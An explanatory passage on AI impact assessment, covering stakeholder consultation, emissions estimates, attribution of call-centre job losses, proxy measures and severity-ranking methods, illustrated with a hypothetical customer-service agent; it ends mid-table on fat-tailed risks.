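BSR's *A Human Rights-Based Approach to Impact Assessment* (2025) gives another way to find the people most at risk, by looking for four kinds of disadvantage. The first three may come from laws that treat a group worse, social customs that do the same, and circumstances such as poverty or disability. The fourth is the easiest to miss because it affects people who need to stay hidden and so cannot speak up for their rights. Among callers to a bank, this might include someone hiding from a violent partner, who cannot safely answer the agent's security questions aloud. If a company cannot reach such people directly, it can consult organisations that work with them.

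Data & Society's *Algorithmic Impact Methods Lab* spent 18 months developing and piloting a method for assessing AI systems that are not yet in use. The assessor first plans which community organisations to approach, then holds two sessions with each group. In the first, the assessor explains AI through either a 90-minute introduction or a 45-minute exercise with ChatGPT. In the second, the assessor asks about people's hopes, expectations and concerns for the system under assessment. This second session can be repeated as the project changes. Finally, the assessor writes a report, which Data & Society recommends publishing and taking back to the participants.

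The first session is useful because people can't say much about a system they don't understand. But the method does not oblige a company to change anything, and the company still chooses what to ask about. If a developer invites callers to discuss the agent's voice and manner, the labellers' pay will probably never come up. Rakova and Dobbe (2023), in *Algorithms as Social-Ecological-Technological Systems*, urge auditors to examine who has the power to set a system's boundaries.

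Consultation also takes time. The OECD says it should be a two-way exchange, held in good faith before major decisions, but accepts that a company with hundreds of AI systems may be unable to consult people about each one. Such a company can hold broader discussions and keep product-by-product consultation for high-risk uses.

### Myanmar, where the assessment came after the harm

Facebook's conduct in Myanmar is a well-known case of a company consulting people too late. For years, people there used the platform to spread hatred of the Rohingya, a mostly Muslim minority. In August 2017 the army began a campaign of killing and burning that drove more than 700,000 Rohingya into Bangladesh. Facebook then commissioned BSR to assess its effects on human rights in the country, and published the assessment in November 2018. BSR consulted people in Myanmar and recommended, among other things, that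 Facebook enforce its rules more strictly, preserve evidence of abuses and prepare for the 2020 election. Facebook agreed that it had not done enough to stop people using its platform to incite violence.

These recommendations were sensible but could do little for people who had already died or fled. A consultation before Facebook grew in Myanmar could have influenced how many Burmese-speaking moderators it hired, or whether it expanded there at all. By 2018, many of those who had suffered most were in refugee camps abroad, which made it harder to find the right people to consult. The Guiding Principles call for assessment before a company enters a market or launches a product, and again when social tensions rise.

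Earlier consultation might still have failed. Local groups had warned Facebook about hate speech years before, and the company did too little about it. People need to be heard early and by someone with the power to change the plan. Thomas and colleagues draw a different lesson from the case, that methods made for other industries can fail if assessors don't adapt them to new technology.

BSR now recommends extra checks wherever there is armed conflict, a contentious election or social upheaval. It is hard to tell whether AI companies do better than Facebook did. By February 2025, large companies had been assessing the human rights effects of AI products for several years, but BSR knew of no stand-alone assessment that any of them had published in full.

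The developer should consult the call-centre workers before the first client signs, while they still work in the same place and can influence the terms. Clients may resist this, because news of possible redundancies could lead to resignations or a strike before the managers have decided anything. The developer could avoid this by talking to a union that represents call-centre workers across the industry, without naming any client. Each client would still have to consult its own staff before deciding how many calls to hand over.

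## Measuring an effect

Consultation can alert a company to an effect it had overlooked, but assessors still have to work out how large the effect is. They do this best for greenhouse gases, where much of the calculation is simple arithmetic.

### Emissions

To estimate emissions, an assessor multiplies the amount of an activity by an emission factor, the amount of gas released per unit of activity. Assessors express different greenhouse gases in carbon dioxide equivalent (CO₂e), the amount of carbon dioxide with the same warming effect. Suppose, in round numbers, that people send a model 1 billion queries, each query uses 0.3 watt-hours of electricity, and generating each kilowatt-hour releases 0.4 kg of CO₂e. The queries would use 300,000 kilowatt-hours and cause 120 tonnes of CO₂e emissions.

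Measured figures can be lower. Google estimated in 2025 that the median text prompt to its Gemini apps used 0.24 Wh and released 0.03 grams of CO₂e, or 30 tonnes for a billion such prompts. Most of the difference comes from the emission factor, which works out to only 0.125 kg per kilowatt-hour in Google's figures. The true total for a billion prompts is probably higher, because a few very long prompts can use far more energy than the median.

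The type of task matters much more than either adjustment. *TokWatt* (Bahi, 2026) collects 134 published estimates of AI energy use and derives a typical value for each type of task. The last column of the table uses the round emission factor of 0.4 kg.

| Task | Typical energy (range) | Emissions from 1 billion tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Short chat answer | 0.34 Wh (0.16–0.99) | 136 tonnes |
| Answer from a reasoning model | 4.7 Wh (1.1–34) | 1,880 tonnes |
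| Task delegated to a coding agent | 150 Wh (60–290) | 60,000 tonnes |

At 100 million calls a year, the invented customer-service agent would emit about 14 tonnes if each call used as much energy as a short answer, and 6,000 tonnes if each used as much as a coding task. The energy used per call is probably in between, and the developer could measure it by metering its servers.

Few companies publish such measurements. Researchers modelled 98 of Bahi's 134 estimates from assumptions about hardware and speed, and metered only 22. The figures for coding agents come from the usage logs of two people. One of them, the climate scientist Zeke Hausfather, estimated in Skeptical Science's *The real energy use of agentic AI* that his median session used about 0.6 kilowatt-hours, with a range from 0.25 to 1.2. The range is wide mainly because no provider discloses how much energy an agent uses to reread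 text it has already processed. *Towards Energy-Efficient Large Language Model Inference* (2026), a review, calls the energy use of agents "largely unexplored".

Open models are easier to study because researchers can run them on their own machines. *Measuring the Inference Energy Efficiency of Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) reports that switching on a model's "thinking" mode multiplied its energy use by about 3.7. Even among models that scored above 80 percent on a difficult mathematics test, energy per correct answer ranged from 1.5 to 50 Wh.

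Estimates also differ because researchers count different things. Google's figure falls from 0.24 to 0.10 Wh if it excludes idle machines, cooling and everything in the server except the active chips. Published estimates for a short chat answer differ by a factor of 100. Bahi took the five that covered similar services, adjusted them to count the same equipment, and found that they differed by at most a factor of 1.8.

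### Life cycle assessment

Life cycle assessment (LCA) is an established method for making such choices explicit. It adds up a product's environmental effects from the extraction of raw materials to disposal. Fernandez, Na and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that developers should apply it to AI models. It has four stages:

1. **Goal and scope.** The assessor chooses a functional unit, which is the service being measured, such as a batch of answered queries. A system boundary then settles which processes to count.
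2. **Inventory.** The assessor lists what goes in and what comes out, including electricity, water, minerals and pollutants.
3. **Impact assessment.** Standard factors convert the inventory into effects such as global warming or damage to health.
4. **Interpretation.** The assessor checks the data, identifies the stages that matter most and tests how far the result depends on the assumptions.

For an AI model, the cost of one answer has three parts:

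*cost per answer = cost of running the model + share of the cost of making the hardware + (cost of experiments and training ÷ number of answers over the model's lifetime)*

The share of the hardware depends on how much of a chip's working life the answer takes up.

The last term can be most of the total or very little of it, depending on how many answers the model gives. In the round-number example, running the model releases 0.12 grams per answer. If experiments and training released 1,000 tonnes, they would add 1 gram per answer for a model that gave 1 billion answers in its lifetime, but 0.01 grams for one that gave 100 billion. Fernandez and colleagues did this calculation for a real model, the small open OLMo 2 7B, and found that emissions per answer depended heavily on total use until the model had answered tens of billions of queries. *What you need to know about AI energy use* (Ostrovsky,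 2026) includes a share of development and estimates 0.6 Wh for a message to a free chatbot, nearly twice Bahi's figure for a short answer.

LCA also shows when reducing an environmental impact at one stage has merely moved it to another. A reasoning model can match a model with more specialised training by computing for longer each time it answers, so a developer that reported only training emissions would appear to have cut emissions that had moved to the model's use.

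Some critics think a full LCA is unnecessary because running models uses most of the energy. Meta and Google have attributed 70 and 60 percent of their AI power use to this stage. Assessing it alone would still leave out about a third of the power use, and the argument fails for models that few people use. A more serious difficulty is that companies keep much of the data secret. Assessors can fill gaps with industry averages, but none of the per-task estimates in Bahi's database includes hardware manufacturing.

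An LCA can also cover local pollutants such as nitrogen dioxide, but a single total gives little information about who breathes them. Unlike carbon dioxide, nitrogen dioxide mainly harms people who live near its source. Its levels spiked in Memphis neighbourhoods near xAI's Colossus 1 data centre after the company installed gas turbines, according to an analysis that Ostrovsky cites.

### Why social effects are harder

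Almost every social effect depends on who experiences it. Social effects also lack a common unit. An assessor can add methane to carbon dioxide because greenhouse gases have an agreed conversion rate, but no such rate exists for a lost job, an hour on hold and a bank's failure to understand a customer's accent.

The baseline is also open to dispute. An assessor could compare a client's staff numbers after it buys the agent with the previous year's numbers, with a projection from its earlier growth, or with the numbers at a firm that never bought the agent. Each comparison gives a different estimate of the jobs lost. *Algorithmic Impact Assessments and Accountability* (Metcalf, Moss and colleagues, 2021) describes the estimation of impacts as "as much a thought experiment as an empirical endeavor".

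Even when everyone accepts the baseline, a change may have several causes. Jamaica's outsourcing industry lost about 20,000 jobs, a third of its total, in two years. In Jamaica Gleaner's *20,000 outsourcing jobs lost, but AI not to blame, say experts* (2026), the head of the industry association cited low productivity, a shortage of workers and Hurricane Melissa, which struck in October 2025. An industry leader may prefer those explanations to AI, but the hurricane alone makes a before-and-after comparison of job numbers an unreliable measure of AI's effect.

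### Attributing 4,000 lost jobs

A comparison group can account for some of these other causes. Suppose that in the year after the 40 client firms start using the agent, they cut 12 percent of their 50,000 call-centre jobs, or 6,000. Similar firms without the agent cut 4 percent over the same year. If the clients would also have cut 4 percent without the agent, they would have cut 2,000 jobs anyway, and the assessor attributes the other 4,000 to the agent. Economists call this method difference-in-differences because it compares the change in one group with the change in another.

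The estimate assumes that staff numbers in the two groups would have changed at the same rate without the agent. But a firm may buy the agent because it already plans to cut costs. It would then have cut staff by more than 4 percent even without the agent, and the true effect would be below 4,000. An assessor can check whether staff numbers in the two groups moved together for several years beforehand. If they did, the assumption is more believable but still unproven, because a client's new chief executive might have ordered the cuts and bought the agent in the same month.

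The comparison also works only if nothing else affects just one of the groups. If one large client closed a site with 1,000 staff because of a fire, a quarter of the estimate would have nothing to do with AI. With only 40 clients, one such event can distort the result.

The method also assumes that the agent does not affect the comparison firms, which is doubtful when those firms compete with the clients for the same business. The table shows how the answer changes if the agent does affect them.

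| What happened at the comparison firms | Cuts they would have made otherwise | Client jobs lost because of AI agents |
|---|---|---|
| The agent did not affect them | 4% | 4,000 |
| They lost business to clients that had become cheaper | 3% | 4,500 |
| They gained customers who disliked talking to the agent | 5% | 3,500 |
| They bought similar agents from other developers | 1% | 5,500 |

In the last case, 5,500 is the loss compared with a world without AI agents. The developer might reply that its clients would otherwise have bought a rival's product, so its own impact is much smaller. Both figures can be correct, because they use different baselines. An assessment should state its baseline, since a developer will prefer the smaller figure and a union the larger.

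None of these figures includes jobs lost at the comparison firms. If those firms employ 100,000 people, each 1% of their workforce that they cut because of the agent adds another 1,000 lost jobs.

A better design would be for the developer to draw lots among 40 clients, offering the agent to 20 in the first year and the other 20 in the second. The firms that had to wait would make a fair comparison group, because neither the developer nor the clients chose which firms waited. Clients might object to the delay, though, and the comparison could still be distorted if firms took business from one another.

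### Call-centre employment in practice

Real data allow a similar comparison, though without random assignment. Revelio Labs' *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking*, published in October 2026, puts the world's call-centre workforce 5.3 percent below its December 2023 peak. Employment was lower than a year earlier in each of the latest eight quarters, but in none of the 62 earlier quarterly readings since 2009. The decline began in high-income countries.

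Those figures show that employment fell, but not why. Revelio's stronger evidence comes from middle-income countries, where call-centre employment tracked other office and administrative work until ChatGPT launched in November 2022. Afterwards, call-centre employment stalled or shrank while other white-collar work kept growing. A general recession can't easily explain this, because it would have affected other office work too.

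Something other than AI that is specific to call centres could still explain the gap between them and the comparison group. Companies may have been reversing their pandemic hiring, or customers may have moved from the telephone to apps that don't use AI. The comparison group is also imperfect, because AI affects other office work too. The gap understates AI's effect on call centres if AI slowed hiring in other office work, and overstates it if AI created jobs there. Revelio's comparison makes AI a plausible cause of some of the decline, but doesn't show how much.

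*AI remains helpful to contact centers* (Ayeng, 2026) reports that an industry association in the Philippines, one of the industry's main centres, counted 1.68 million contact-centre workers in 2026, 4 percent more than before. The association has an interest in reassuring customers and recruits, but its figures do not contradict Revelio's, because the Philippines can gain jobs while the world as a whole loses them. The growth also does not show that AI had no effect, because the workforce might have grown faster without it. *The Philippine Paradox* (Ammachchi, 2026) reports that the industry's export revenue is still rising while its job growth is slowing. This is consistent with rising output per worker, but higher prices or a change in the type of work could produce the same pattern.

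AI might even have helped the Philippines. Emma Harrington, an economist at the University of Virginia, told Fortune (2026) that countries can trade labour more easily when software reduces language barriers. An earlier study found that automatic translation of eBay listings raised international exports by 17.5 percent. If the same thing is happening in call centres, AI may be moving some jobs from rich countries to poorer ones while removing others. A national total combines the two effects. To separate them, researchers would need to know which firms use AI agents and where each firm's calls used to go.

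### Loneliness and AI companions

Researchers have years of employment records from before AI arrived, but they often study the psychological effects of chatbots with a single survey. In November 2026 the polling company Gallup published a survey of about 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries. Gault (2026) writes in *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* that a third had used AI as a companion, and that those who used it as a friend reported more loneliness.

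Gallup's researchers said they could not tell whether lonely people turn to AI, whether AI companions affect people's social lives, or whether something else explains the link. A survey taken at one moment can show how common a habit is and who has it, but not what the same people would have been like without it.

A third factor can make a correlation misleading. Spark & Stitch Institute's *Getting Closer* describes research in which the teenagers who did not use AI were the most socially isolated. They were also the poorest group, and poverty could explain both their isolation and their lack of access to AI, so the finding does not show that AI reduces loneliness. The same research found the most high-risk use in a small group who gave AI human roles, so an average across all users could hide the people most likely to be harmed.

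Researchers could learn more by following the same people for several years to see whether loneliness or the use of a companion came first. But an outside event, such as a move to a new town, could still have led to both. An experiment could pay a randomly chosen group to stop using a companion for two months. This would give good evidence about those people over that period, but little about someone who has relied on a chatbot since the age of nine. Developers could give independent researchers records of use, with users' consent, so that the researchers need not rely on what people remember.

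### Putting a price on social effects

Money is the obvious candidate for a common unit of social effects. The best-known attempt to use it is social return on investment (SROI), which charities and social enterprises use to show what their work is worth. The assessor lists a project's outcomes, counts the people affected and subtracts what would have happened anyway. The assessor then gives each outcome a price and divides the total by the amount invested. If a retraining scheme for dismissed call-centre workers costs $1 million and produces benefits valued at $3 million, its ratio is 3 to 1.

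Its main weakness is that the assessor chooses many of the prices. If each of the 4,000 people who lose their jobs loses $5,000 a year in pay for two years, the total is $40 million, which the assessor could check against pay records. The assessor must also price the distress of dismissal. Pricing it at the cost of a short course of counselling, say $1,000 each, adds $4 million. Another common method is to estimate how much extra income would make people as satisfied with their lives as they were before. If that gives $15,000 each, distress adds $60 million. If the clients save $70 million, the agent produces a net gain of $26 million at the first price and a net loss of $30 million at the second, even though the workers' distress is the same.

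A single total also hides who gains and who loses. The savings go to the client firms and perhaps their customers, while the losses fall on the workers. And if assessors base prices on what people would pay to avoid a harm, they will value the same harm less when it happens to someone poor.

Monetary estimates are more reliable when they measure money that is actually paid or received. Metcalf and colleagues describe fiscal impact assessment, which compares a town's finances after a development with what they would have been without it. In a town where several clients employ most of the call-centre staff, the council could estimate the lost tax revenue and the extra demand for its services. This would cover only a small part of the harm, but the council could later check the estimate against its accounts. SROI is still useful for comparing versions of the same project, such as retraining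 schemes of different lengths, as long as the assessor uses the same prices for each, but it is a poor basis for deciding whether a product's gains justify its harm to other people.

### When the measure drifts from the harm

Prices are an extreme case of a wider problem. Metcalf and colleagues argue that an impact, as assessors measure it, is always a proxy for harm. For example, an environmental assessor estimates how much a project will raise the level of a pollutant in a river, but the harm is a child's illness, an inedible crop or the loss of a place to swim. Linking the measurement to the illness takes several kinds of expert, such as a chemist who knows how a toxin moves through groundwater and a doctor who knows what it does to the body. If nobody makes that link, a company can meet its target for the river while people downstream continue to fall ill.

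Metcalf and colleagues think AI is especially prone to this, because organisations may choose measures that suit their own procedures but are too distant from people's experience. Call centres already have plenty of such measures. Suppose a client judges the agent by average call length, which falls in the first month because some callers give up when the agent keeps misunderstanding them. The managers report better service. The share of calls that end without a transfer to a human would rise for the same reason. To measure the harm more directly, the client could ring a sample of callers a week later, including people who hung up, and ask whether they had solved their problem.

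The figure of 4,000 lost jobs is also a proxy for harm. Revelio followed call-centre workers who moved to other jobs, and only 10.8 percent moved into technical support, customer success, or software and data, where median pay was 7 to 13 percent higher. Half went to other customer service, sales or office jobs, usually for less pay. Data like these describe the harm better than a count of jobs, though they still leave out harms such as having to move away from a sick parent. A firm may dismiss nobody and shrink only by not replacing people who leave, but school-leavers in the town still lose a way into office work.

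Measures closer to the harm tend to be slower and more expensive, and they are harder to compare between firms. Giving up standard measures would therefore be unreasonable. A client could track call lengths daily and interview callers twice a year, and stop relying on call lengths if the interviews showed that service was getting worse.

### Default assumptions and small harms

Regulators of chemicals and radiation have argued about measurement for more than fifty years. The AI policy researcher Miranda Bogen (2026), in *What if AI systems are the forever chemicals of our time?*, thinks AI will follow a similar course. In the 1970s, US agencies studying substances such as asbestos and formaldehyde drew very different conclusions from the same experiments because they made different assumptions about how results from high doses in rats apply to low doses in people.

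The usual assumption about radiation is that any dose adds a risk of cancer in proportion to its size. The main alternative is that doses below a threshold are essentially harmless. Direct evidence about very low doses is weak, so the choice of assumption can change a risk estimate by orders of magnitude. In May 2025 President Trump ordered the US nuclear regulator to reconsider the proportional assumption and adopt fixed limits. Bogen concludes that "whoever controls the default assumptions controls the conclusions", noting that the order cited no new evidence.

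The same choice arises with the customer-service agent. Suppose it wastes two minutes for each of 10 million callers. If the assessor counts every minute, the measured loss is about 333,000 hours, roughly what 185 people work in a year. If the assessor ignores delays under five minutes, the measured loss is zero. A developer could choose the five-minute threshold for reasons that sound purely technical, and few readers of the assessment would notice.

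Bogen also argues that small harms accumulate and are hard to see. A job applicant can complain if software rejects them outright, but if it ranks certain applicants slightly lower every time, no single decision looks unfair, and over a career the effect may be just as serious. A caller whom the agent often misunderstands may reach it at a bank, an insurer and an airline in the same week, because all three are clients of the same developer. Each client would record one slightly longer call. Only the developer, or a researcher who followed individual callers across companies, could discover that the same people were having trouble at all of them.

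The comparison with chemicals has limits, some of which Bogen acknowledges. AI models change in ways that chemicals do not, and restricting software that produces text can also restrict free expression. No one has shown that dependence on a chatbot, for example, increases with use as steadily as radiation risk is assumed to increase with dose. The history is most useful for showing how disputes over measurement arise.

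The US National Research Council's 1983 report, known as the Red Book, recommended that agencies separate the scientific question of how large a risk is from the political question of how much risk to accept. People still argued afterward, but it was clearer what they disagreed about. An assessor of the customer-service agent could apply the same principle by publishing the main assumptions before collecting any data, then giving the result under each reasonable alternative. For job losses at the client firms, the assessor would report a central estimate of 4,000 and a range of 3,500 to 5,500, and explain which assumption leads to each number.

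## Ranking effects, including unlikely catastrophes

A thorough assessment of the customer-service agent would list many effects, including 4,000 lost jobs, 333,000 wasted hours, some carbon dioxide emissions, and several others that may never happen. The developer and its clients could not deal with all of them at once, so they need to rank them. Human rights due diligence ranks effects by severity.

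### What makes an effect severe

Under the UN's Guiding Principles, the severity of a harm depends on its "scale, scope and irremediable character". Scale is how grave the harm is, scope is how many people it reaches, and irremediable character is how hard it is to put those people back in a position at least as good as before. According to the UN's 2012 guide to interpreting the principles, compensation counts as repair only to the extent that it does this. A leaked diagnosis is therefore harder to repair than lost wages, because back pay can restore much of what a dismissed worker lost but no payment can make the diagnosis secret again.

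A harm can be severe on one of these grounds alone, though grave and widespread harms are often also the hardest to repair. Delay can make a harm worse. In the guide's example, unfairly dismissed workers may move away to look for work if the company takes too long, which makes them harder to reinstate. Companies that cannot address every harm at once should therefore start with those that are most severe or that delay would make irreparable.

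Likelihood matters less than severity in ranking human rights harms. In ordinary risk management, a company multiplies the size of a loss by its probability, so a rare disaster can rank below a frequent nuisance. The UN guide says that a low probability alone cannot justify giving a severe human rights harm a lower priority. A company has a better reason to wait if it could easily repair the harm. One argument for giving probability less weight is that a company with 100 warehouses can treat an occasional fire as a running cost, but someone whose medical records leak gets no benefit from the thousands of people whose records stayed private.

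The guide's rule only sets the order of work, and the company remains responsible for harms further down the list. But anyone can imagine a horrifying outcome for almost any product, so if probability hardly counts, imaginary disasters could take money and attention from harms that are certain. Often the top items don't compete, because different people handle them. Security engineers can prevent a leak, for example, while managers negotiate with a union about jobs. When harms do compete for the same budget, the company needs a minimum standard of evidence for putting a harm on the list.

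### Double materiality

Sustainability reporting uses severity to decide what a company must tell the public. A topic is "material" if it is important enough to report, and under double materiality it can qualify through either the company's effects on the world or effects on the company's finances. EFRAG, an advisory association, drafts the European Union's reporting standards for the European Commission. The general part, *ESRS 1* (2026), contains the current rules, which use a different test for each kind of effect.

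| Kind of effect | How the company judges it |
|---|---|
| Harm that has already happened | Severity |
| Harm that may happen | Severity and likelihood together |
| Possible harm to human rights | Severity takes precedence over likelihood |
| Benefit to people or the environment | Scale and scope, plus likelihood if it has not happened yet |
| Effect on the company's own finances | Likelihood and size of the financial effect |

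Under the first two rows, the test for a company's job losses may change from one year to the next. Before a client installs the agent, redundancies are a possible harm, and the client can dispute how likely they are. After the client has dismissed people, only the severity of the harm matters.

Companies must not subtract benefits from harms. If the agent gives a million callers quicker answers and puts 4,000 people out of work, the developer must assess the two effects separately. It also can't present a retraining scheme for those workers as a benefit, because the scheme only reduces a harm its product helped cause. It can't lower its rating of a future harm because of a safeguard it has promised but not yet implemented. These rules prevent much of what makes corporate reports misleading, and they would suit AI well.

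The EU published the revised standards in its Official Journal on 21 September 2026, according to Forvis Mazars' *Navigating the revised ESRS*. They apply to financial years starting in 2027 or later, and companies may use them a year early. One aim of the revision was to save companies work. A company does not have to score its effects, and it can judge a whole topic "top-down" from its business model, industry and locations without examining every effect. Belgium's institute of auditors, IBR-IRE, expects reviewers to concentrate on the quality of that reasoning and on whether companies have studied the less obvious topics (*EC Delegated Regulation on Revised ESRS (3 July 2026) vs EFRAG Technical*).

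AI is likely to be one of the less obvious topics. Walsh (2026) observes in *How companies can manage AI use through materiality, measurement & reporting* that early reports under the EU's rules tend to treat AI as part of broader topics, such as the workforce or business conduct. A client's report might therefore mention redundancies in one chapter and customer complaints in another without naming the AI agent that caused both.

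The standards also require companies to look for effects in the areas where material ones are likely to arise. This is sensible for a supermarket, which cannot investigate every conceivable accident, but an AI developer could leave out an unlikely catastrophe before anyone had considered how severe it would be. If the developer did find the danger, it would have to report it under a separate heading, since the standard topics were not written with such dangers in mind.

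### Scoring methods for AI

Reporting standards leave companies a lot of freedom, but when the EU Agency for Fundamental Rights (FRA) interviewed AI developers, deployers and experts, it found that many did not know how to assess or reduce risks to fundamental rights systematically. Governments and standards bodies have produced several methods to help them.

Canada's is the most mechanical. Federal departments must complete a questionnaire about any system that makes or supports administrative decisions, first at the design stage and again before it goes into use. According to the Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, 65 questions about risk carry up to 169 points and 41 questions about mitigation carry up to 77. The percentage of risk points decides the system's level:

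- Level I, little or no impact: up to 25 percent
- Level II, moderate impact: 26 to 50 percent
- Level III, high impact: 51 to 75 percent
- Level IV, very high impact: 76 percent or more

A department that earns at least 80 percent of the mitigation points can deduct 15 percent from its risk score. Suppose a system has 90 risk points, or 53 percent, which puts it at Level III. If the department earns 62 mitigation points, it can reduce the score to 76.5, or 45 percent, which moves the system to Level II, but with 61 the system stays at Level III. The level determines requirements such as outside review and the degree of human involvement in decisions.

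In the Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* for a system that helps manage employment insurance work, an earlier version of the questionnaire gave the system a score of 30 and put it at Level I. The system therefore needed no peer review or public notice.

Hundreds of officials can apply a fixed questionnaire in the same way, and outsiders can see how they reached the result. But the total can hide a severe effect because the other questions dilute it. Questions about data carry up to 55 points, slightly more than the 52 for questions about the system's effects. A system with the worst possible answer to every question about effects, and no points for anything else, would score 31 percent and count as having moderate impact, though few real systems would combine those answers. The tool's instructions also tell departments to choose the lowest-scoring option when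 they do not know an answer, so a department that has investigated less can get a lower score.

The World Privacy Forum (2024), a research group, warns that scores from such tools can create new risks when users make errors or misinterpret the scores, especially if the tool has little documentation. For instance, a department might read "Level I" as a finding that its system is safe, although the level only determines what paperwork is required.

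ISO/IEC 42005, an international standard published in 2025, takes almost the opposite approach and provides no common formula for ranking effects. It guides an organisation through an AI impact assessment, from deciding when to do one to recording, approving and reviewing the result, and covers effects on individuals, groups and society. Each organisation sets its own impact scales and thresholds for uses that need special care or that it will not allow. Two of the 40 client firms could therefore follow the standard faithfully and rank the same effect very differently.

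The Catalan Data Protection Authority's method lies somewhere between these. The authority's *Global Awards Entry Form 2025* (2025) describes it as a procedure, a template and four real cases, which organisations outside the EU can also use. On 7 October 2026 the authority released free software that takes the user through the procedure. *APDCAT releases free tool scoring AI impact on fundamental rights* (Rijo, 2026) explains that the user describes the system, selects the rights it may affect and gives four ratings for each right. The user then adds mitigation measures, and the software recalculates the remaining risk. The authority points out that the results depend on what the organisation enters, so the software can help organise an assessment but doesn't make the organisation's answers more honest.

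Alessandro Mantelero, a law professor in Turin who led the group that developed the Catalan method, also wrote a May 2026 note for the European Commission's research directorate. The note advises scientists who apply for EU research money and the experts who review their projects. *Commission rights method flags AI credit scoring and insurance pricing* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the note rates the risk to each right as low, medium, high or very high, based on how likely and how grave the harm is, how many people are exposed to it, and how hard it is to repair.

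The note gives no numerical score and does not average the ratings across rights. Mantelero (2024) had already argued for this approach and criticised Canada's tool in *The Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment (FRIA) in the AI Act*. The main problem with an average is that a low risk to one right can conceal a very high risk to another. If an agent threatens callers' privacy, the fact that it has no effect on their freedom of expression does not reduce that threat.

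Mantelero's method also differs from the UN's in counting the number of people exposed as part of likelihood rather than severity. If harms are ranked by severity first, a harm to many people therefore gets more priority under the UN's definition than under his.

The note is not official EU guidance, and most of the websites it cites date from research in early 2024. Its most useful practical warning is its finding that the data protection assessments EU law already requires pay little attention in practice to rights other than data protection, although in theory they cover all the rights that data processing might affect. A client that relied on one would probably notice the danger of a leak but overlook callers whom the agent cannot understand.

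A government with hundreds of systems needs a rule for deciding which of them get outside review, and separate ratings that are never averaged do not provide one. It could base the decision on each system's highest rating. This would keep the consistency of Canada's approach without letting a system's harmless features cancel out a dangerous one, although more systems would probably need review.

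### Three effects of the agent, ranked twice

The choice of method can reverse a ranking. Suppose some of the 40 clients are health insurers, whose callers tell the agent about their illnesses. An assessor rates three possible effects from 1 to 4 on likelihood and on three aspects of severity: gravity, reach and difficulty of repair. The assessor then ranks the effects twice, first by multiplying the average severity rating by likelihood, and then by adding up the severity ratings and ignoring likelihood.

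| Effect | Gravity | Reach | Difficulty of repair | Likelihood | Average severity × likelihood | Total severity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Call-centre staff lose their jobs | 3 | 3 | 2 | 4 | 10.7 | 8 |
| Callers with some accents get worse service | 2 | 3 | 2 | 4 | 9.3 | 7 |
| Callers' medical data leaks | 4 | 3 | 4 | 1 | 3.7 | 11 |

The first method ranks the leak last, far behind the others, and the second ranks it first, even though the assessor's ratings are the same in both.

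The first method depends heavily on the likelihood rating, which is usually the least certain rating. If the assessor raised the leak's likelihood from 1 to 3, its score would rise from 3.7 to 11, above that of the job losses. A developer that wanted the leak to look unimportant could rate it as unlikely, and nobody could easily prove the developer wrong until the data leaked.

Multiplying likelihood by gravity is also doubtful, because the ratings put effects in order without measuring how much they differ. If a likelihood of 4 means near certainty and a likelihood of 1 means a chance of one in a thousand, as they might, the first is about a thousand times as likely, not four times. A gravity of 4 may likewise be far more than twice as bad as a gravity of 2. The product is therefore not an estimate of expected harm, although it looks like one.

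Adding the severity ratings has a similar weakness. If the agent gave one caller fatally wrong advice about medicine, the ratings might be 4 for gravity, 1 for reach and 4 for difficulty of repair. The total of 9 is only one point higher than the total for the job losses, although the UN and the EU both accept that a single factor can make a harm severe. Using each effect's highest rating instead would avoid this but produce many ties. The separate ratings are therefore worth showing next to any ranking, so that readers can see what produced it.

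Mantelero's method would give a third result, rating the leak and the unequal service separately because the leak affects the right to privacy and unequal service may affect the right to equal treatment. A test based on rights might again not cover the job losses, so an assessor would have to add them under a separate heading.

In this case the severity-first order is probably the better way to decide what the developer should do first. Before any client signs a contract, the developer can limit how long the agent keeps medical details, and it can't undo a leak. It should not treat the job losses as less important just because it works on them second.

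### Worst cases in American environmental law

The leak is unlikely, but companies have plenty of experience with leaks. It is harder to decide what to do about disasters that have never happened. US environmental law has dealt with this question since the 1970s.

Under regulations that the White House's Council on Environmental Quality issued in 1978, an agency that wanted to go ahead without important information, because it could not obtain it or could do so only at exorbitant cost, had to include a "worst case analysis" in its environmental impact statement. It also had to indicate how probable the worst case was. In 1983 a federal appeals court applied the rule to a plan to bring oil supertankers into Galveston Bay in Texas. The court held that the Army Corps of Engineers had to analyse the effects of a tanker losing its whole cargo in the bay, which the Corps had not done because it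 thought such an accident too remote.

Agencies complained that the rule had no limit, because someone could always think of a worse case. The rule could also lead to statements full of speculation, with little about more probable harms. In 1986 the council replaced it. Agencies now had to state what information was missing and why it mattered, summarise the credible scientific evidence, and evaluate the effects using generally accepted methods. They still had to consider unlikely catastrophes, provided that the analysis had credible scientific support, did not rest on pure conjecture and stayed within reason. The Supreme Court accepted the change in 1989, in a case about a proposed ski resort in Washington State and its effect on mule deer.

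The new rule left room for dispute about harms whose probability nobody could calculate. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission declined to study the environmental effects of a terrorist attack on a store of spent nuclear fuel in California, partly because it could not quantify the risk. In 2006 a federal appeals court ruled that this reason was inadequate. In 2009 another appeals court disagreed that agencies had to consider terrorism at all, because it considered a nuclear licence too remote a cause of an attack. The same argument would arise if a criminal used an AI model to make a weapon.

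The council has repealed its regulations, so no government-wide version of the rule now exists. NEPA still requires agencies to consider "reasonably foreseeable" effects, a phrase Congress added in 2023, but each agency's own procedures now determine how it treats an unlikely catastrophe. In 2025, the Supreme Court told judges to give agencies substantial deference on how far their studies should go.

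The 1986 test would still be a good starting point for AI. It would exclude disasters that are merely imagined but include those with a plausible mechanism and some experimental support. For example, if a controlled trial showed that a model helped untrained people plan the production of a pathogen, a developer could not dismiss the danger just because nobody had yet used a model that way. But the developer would often hold the evidence, and an outside assessor can't judge whether a danger is credible without access to the developer's tests.

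### When rare disasters dominate the total

In a 2009 paper on climate change, the economist Martin Weitzman gave a mathematical argument that extreme outcomes can dominate a decision even if they are very improbable. Whether they do depends on how quickly the probability falls as the outcomes get worse.

The table shows two invented patterns for a company's annual losses from accidents. In the first, the probability falls much faster than the losses grow, which statisticians call a thin tail. In the second, each loss is ten times as large as the one before but one-fifth as likely, which is a fat tail.

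| Size of loss | Thin tail: chance per year | Expected loss | Fat tail: chance per year | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1 million | 1 in 10 | $100,000 | 1 in 10 | $100,000 |
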